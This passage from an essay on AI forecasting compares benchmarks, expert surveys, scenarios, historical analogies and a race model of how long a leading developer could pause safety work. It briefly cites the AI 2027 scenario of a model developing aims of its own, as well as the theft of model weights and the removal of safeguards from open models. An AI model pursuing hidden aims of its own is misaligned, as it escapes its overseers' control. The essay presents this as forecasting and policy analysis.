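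The tests go out of date too. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that it is a mistake to compare models from every period on one set of tests, because each test reflects when it was designed. An old test stops separating good models from better ones once they all score near the maximum, and an early model may score zero on a new test.

Surveys can cover things that nobody can measure yet, but the wording of the questions affects the answers. In 2023 Grace and colleagues surveyed thousands of AI researchers, whose combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the question was about every occupation instead, the date was 2116, even though occupations are made up of tasks. Since 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has been surveying a standing panel of experts, so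 it can track how their opinions change and later score their answers. The scores will show which experts to trust on short-term questions, but they can't remove the effect of wording.

Scenario writers have more possibilities than they can consider. Convergence Analysis, a research group that recommends scenario planning for AI, gives a small example in which three possible dates for AGI and three levels of difficulty in making it safe produce nine scenarios, few enough for a planner to consider each. Hua and Belfield used five variables to study European competition law, which gave 486 combinations, so they examined the variables one at a time. That saves work but misses cases where two variables matter together. For example, early AGI might be welcome if making it safe is easy but disastrous if it is hard. Kilian and colleagues had 14 variables and more than 15 million combinations. They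 surveyed experts and grouped the answers into four scenarios, which can be no more reliable than the experts' forecasts.

Case studies can also reduce the number of scenarios by showing which conditions are hard to combine. After the failure of the Baruch Plan, a scenario writer should hesitate to include a scenario in which a rival that expects to catch up accepts a treaty that freezes the leader's advantage. Scenarios, in turn, help forecasters decide which probabilities to estimate. If a policy fails in two of nine scenarios, the forecaster knows to ask how likely those two are.

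### From a lesson to a measurement and back

A case study can show researchers what to monitor, and monitoring can give forecasters data to project. For example, factories gained little from electric motors until their owners rebuilt the factories around them. A researcher who knows this will monitor what share of firms have reorganised their work around AI, as well as how many pay for it. A technical forecaster can then project the share of reorganised firms a few years ahead.

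Researchers can then use a formal model to test whether the causal story is consistent. Suppose, to use invented figures, that firms producing 10% of national output reorganise each year and each becomes 20% more productive. Output would rise by about 2% a year. That would be a boom, but far below the 30% annual growth that Davidson thought AI might bring. Anyone who expects 30% must rely on another mechanism, such as AI that does research or builds more AI. A scenario writer can then combine the pieces and ask what happens if a boom, mass layoffs and an election come in the same year.

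New measurements can also rule out an analogy. Vermeer's comparison of nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering gives a government three things to monitor: how dangerous AI is, how many resources it takes to acquire, and whether it has physical parts that somebody can control. A government might have chosen the nuclear analogy in spring 2026 because only a few companies had AI that was very good at hacking. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that an open model has now matched one of the leading closed models of June on three simulated networks, though neither completed the hardest one. Anyone with enough chips can run the open model and remove its safeguards, and its developer can't recall it. The government can therefore no longer control who has finished models at that level, and the failed controls on encryption become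 the closer comparison. The nuclear analogy might still suit the training of stronger models.

But a single measurement is not enough to discard an analogy. In July, British and American government testers published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026), which covered the previous Kimi model. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that the model scored 32.2% overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2%. An official who looked only at that result might have concluded that the nuclear comparison would hold for a long time.

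In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, an expert group led by Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) counts historical comparison, modelling, simulation and deliberate attempts to make a system fail as evidence that a government may use before anyone has been harmed. They point out that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do great damage. They also accept that no two technological changes are entirely parallel, and recommend rules that generate new evidence, such as a system for reporting harm from AI. Those reports could help show whether AI companies hide dangers as tobacco companies did.

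Critics can accept one kind of evidence in a report and reject another. The Internet Governance Project's *A Review of the Draft Report of the California Working Group* (2025) has a section headed "Really Bad History" and objects to anticipatory governance, the practice of preparing rules before the harm is clear. But it praises the draft's advice to concentrate on marginal risk, the danger AI adds beyond that of search engines and other earlier technologies. Testers can estimate marginal risk without relying on historical cases such as the tobacco industry.

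### Planning for a world like today's

Historical comparison assumes that AI will resemble something in the past, while nearcasting assumes that the world will still resemble the present when advanced AI arrives. *Framing AI strategy* (Stein-Perlman, 2023) breaks nearcasting into a series of questions, starting with what a near future in which somebody could develop powerful AI would look like, what people should aim for in it, and what governments and companies could do. The remaining questions are how the real future will probably differ and whether that changes the advice. Karnofsky's 2022 example was an imaginary company that expected to be able to build transformative AI within about a year, using much the same training methods as real companies did then.

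The assumption makes planning concrete, because a planner can ask what an existing regulator could do in the next six months instead of what humanity should do by 2050. The assumption is also most realistic if advanced AI comes soon, when people will have the least time to prepare. Karnofsky hoped to repeat the exercise as the world changed and learn from how the conclusions shifted.

Stein-Perlman gives history only a small role, suggesting that lists of what similar actors have done before might illustrate the options and build intuition. Researchers could also use history to check whether institutions can act as fast as a nearcast requires. Anyone whose plan relies on Congress creating an AI regulator within three months should explain why it would act faster than it did on atomic energy, when it took until 1946, a year after Hiroshima, to decide who would have domestic control.

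The most serious objection is that the world may change too soon. *The first type of transformative AI*, an essay from the research group Forethought, warns that earlier AI systems may transform the world before the ones planners most worry about arrive, which could make most of the planners' preparation nearly worthless. The essay compares several routes to AGI. In one, AI improves itself quietly inside a company and AGI arrives in a world much like ours, so planners should prepare to automate safety research and perhaps to coordinate a slowdown. In another, AI speeds up the economy first. AI is then a much bigger political issue by the time anyone can build AGI, and governments may struggle to keep up with industry.

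A nearcast guides planners well on the first route but poorly on the second. There are signs of both routes in late 2026, since METR found faster research inside Anthropic and AI companies' revenue was growing several-fold a year. Planners could therefore write a second version of the nearcast, in which AI has already changed politics and the economy, and give priority to measures that appear in both versions. Electrification and the railways would be more useful for the second version, because they show how a technology creates industries and political conflicts while it is still being developed.

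### Working backward from 2045

On 12 June 2024, RAND and the Long Run Institute, which applies history to present-day decisions, held a one-day workshop in Washington that combined case studies with imagined futures. *Applying History to Inform Anticipatory AI Governance* (Lempert, Welburn and colleagues, 2025) describes the workshop. The organisers used backcasting, in which people start from a future they would like and work out how the world could get there. The organisers hoped that history would make the results more realistic and remind people how different from the present a society can be.

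The 12 participants included business leaders, financiers, technologists, government staff and two former members of Congress, one from each party. Most already had some connection to RAND or the institute. They split into two groups, each with its own scenario for 2045. In "Rising Choir", an AI tool gathers the opinions of billions of people for direct democracy, robots do more than 95% of daily tasks, and the world economy is twenty times larger. In "The Singularis", people with AI enhancements live peacefully beside people without them, and everyone works about ten hours a week. Each group imagined that it had written a bestseller in 2045 about how its scenario came about, and a journalist interviewed the groups' spokespeople as if they were the authors.

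Over lunch, the institute's staff presented three case studies from the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, on machines that displaced workers, the booms and busts that came with electricity and similar technologies, and monopolies. The groups then revised their stories.

In the morning, both groups spent much of their time criticising the scenarios. One group doubted that AI could make the economy twenty times larger by 2045 (which would take growth of about 16% a year from 2025), because new technology has not always raised productivity. After lunch the discussions broadened. The first group talked about rebuilding twentieth-century institutions. The second talked about regulation, and argued over whether regulation or trade unions had killed innovation on the railways. By the end, many participants expected AI to concentrate economic power, and they discussed more flexible regulation,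 new approaches to monopolies and cooperation among many countries.

Lempert and colleagues say the case studies seemed to play an important part in this shift, but acknowledge that they did not formally evaluate it. The discussion might have broadened anyway, because people often criticise a scenario before they start to build on it. The organisers had also sent everyone a 30-page account of the cases beforehand, so the cases could have influenced the morning discussion too. Both groups heard the same presentation, so there was no comparison group. For future workshops, Lempert and colleagues suggest surveying people before and after, analysing what they say, and giving the case studies to only some groups.

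The choice of cases may also have influenced the conclusions. All three were about technologies that changed society over decades, and in the afternoon one group concluded that AI would be less transformative than some people expect. Its members may already have thought so, but they might have talked more about secrecy and war if they had heard about the atomic bomb at lunch. The organisers deliberately left catastrophes out of the exercise, so it could not show whether history helps people prepare for one.

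The AI Futures Project also wrote a hopeful scenario in 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* calls it a wish list, not a prediction. The scenario begins on much the same dangerous path as *AI 2027*, then describes the best course the group can think of for the United States. Case studies can test such a plan step by step, because each step assumes that some institution can do a particular thing. For example, if a step requires a country to share its lead, the founding of Intelsat is some evidence that this can happen, and the Baruch Plan is evidence of how it fails.

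### Would a leading developer have time to pause?

Suppose the company with the best AI model wants to stop improving it for a while and work on safety, but fears that a less careful rival will overtake it. How long could it pause before being overtaken? How long a pause the safety work needs is also a matter of judgement, and proposals range from 60 to 90 days (Amodei) to many years (Lifland).

The atomic bomb suggests that a leader can have plenty of time when it has only one serious follower. The first Soviet test came 49 months after the first American one, even though Soviet spies had stolen the design. In AI, there are many more followers. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes three American companies at the frontier and a changing group of dozens of strong Chinese ones. A leader with many followers stays ahead only until the fastest one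 catches up, so it will usually have less time than the average follower's delay suggests.

Recent measurements show leads of months. Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a general index, which it has used to compare open models with the best closed ones and Chinese models with American ones.

| Comparison | Lead | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Best public closed model over best open model, December 2026 | 93 days | Raschka |
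| Same comparison on another index, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
| Closed over open models on hacking tasks, estimated in July 2026 | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| American over Chinese models since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 | Epoch AI |

These figures probably understate the lead. Epoch AI gets four months by counting an open model as caught up once its score is not significantly worse, and the figure rises to six months if the open model has to score higher. *How far behind are open models?*, an online analysis, compares public tests with private ones that developers cannot practise on, and finds that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Companies may also have stronger unreleased models. The lead also varies by skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts open models about seven months behind on a test of understanding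 photographs of furniture assembly.

The leading American companies are much closer to one another. On Epoch AI's index, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 156.6 in February 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, released on 5 March, scored 156.1, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 156.2 six weeks later. These differences are well within the margins of error, so it is hard to say which company was ahead. AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which Anthropic and OpenAI announced within weeks of each other, both made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen.

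These figures all show how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level, but a company that wants to pause needs to know how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current level. A simple race model can estimate this. If the leader is *g* points ahead and gains *l* points a year during its pause, while the follower gains *f* points a year, the lead lasts *g*/(*f* − *l*) years.

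According to Epoch AI, the best models have gained 14 points a year since September 2024. In early 2026 the best open models were 8 points behind on average. If the leader stops and the followers gain 14 points a year, they catch up in 8/14 of a year, or about seven months. If the leader slows to half its usual pace, its lead lasts about fourteen months. But its model becomes 8 points more capable in that time, so the safety researchers are studying a model that keeps changing.

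For the case of a close American rival, we can compare OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.4 in April, with Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was 2.7 points behind. The next table shows how long the lead would last if the leader stopped completely.

| Follower | At the usual pace | At twice the pace | At half the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best open model, 8 points behind | 6.9 months | 3.4 months | 13.7 months |
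| Close American rival, 2.7 points behind | 2.3 months | 1.2 months | 4.6 months |

Followers could speed up if AI begins to do much of their research. They could also slow down if the leader releases nothing new, because some of them train their models on the answers of the leader's models (distillation) and would have less to copy. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that American export controls and a crackdown on distillation could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind. Past trends do not show whether followers will speed up or slow down. Open models' delay in hacking fell from 6–10 months through most of 2025 to 4–7 months by July 2026, while their average delay on Epoch AI's general index grew from three months to four.

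A company might also try to build a bigger lead before pausing. If AI doubled the company's pace to 28 points a year while the followers stayed at 14, its lead over open models would grow from 8 points to 15 in six months, enough for a pause of about thirteen months. But by then its model would be 14 points more capable and presumably more dangerous. The plan also fails if the followers get the same help from AI.

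The race model leaves out theft and panic, which scenarios and games can include. In *AI 2027*, Chinese spies steal the leading American company's model. By the time the company finds signs that a later model has aims of its own, its Chinese rival is only about two months behind. Gruetzemacher (2024) describes the lessons of 43 role-playing games about AI races. Players often reached international agreements, but these came under strain. Cybersecurity mattered a great deal, and unexpected crises could change the course of events. The games don't show how likely any of this is, but they do show what the formula leaves out, such as theft of the leader's weights, which can reduce *g* to zero in a day.

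Karnofsky's nearcast assumed that its imaginary company could delay its AI by 6 to 24 months without a competitor releasing a similar but less safe system. He gave two possible reasons: the company might have a large lead, or its competitors might be about as cautious. In 2026 the measurements make it doubtful that a lead would allow a delay beyond the lower end of that range, so the assumption now depends mainly on competitors being cautious.

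The answers run from a few weeks to four years, and averaging them would be a mistake. The current measurements should count most, because they concern the companies that would be racing. The four-year lead should count for little, because it reflected how long the Soviet Union took to build a nuclear industry, whereas AI companies near the front already have data centres and trained staff. The race model can show how the answer changes with the followers' pace, but that pace has to come from other evidence.

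The atomic case is more useful as a warning that a leader may overestimate its lead, as Groves did. A company that sees only its rivals' released models could make a similar mistake, so before pausing, it should try to find out what they have not released.

On this evidence, a leading American company could probably pause for 60 to 90 days without open-weight or Chinese developers catching up, unless somebody stole its model. It might still lose its lead to another American company, which is a reason to require all of them to pause by law. A pause of a year or two would be too long for any company acting alone, and would require the Chinese developers to stop as well.
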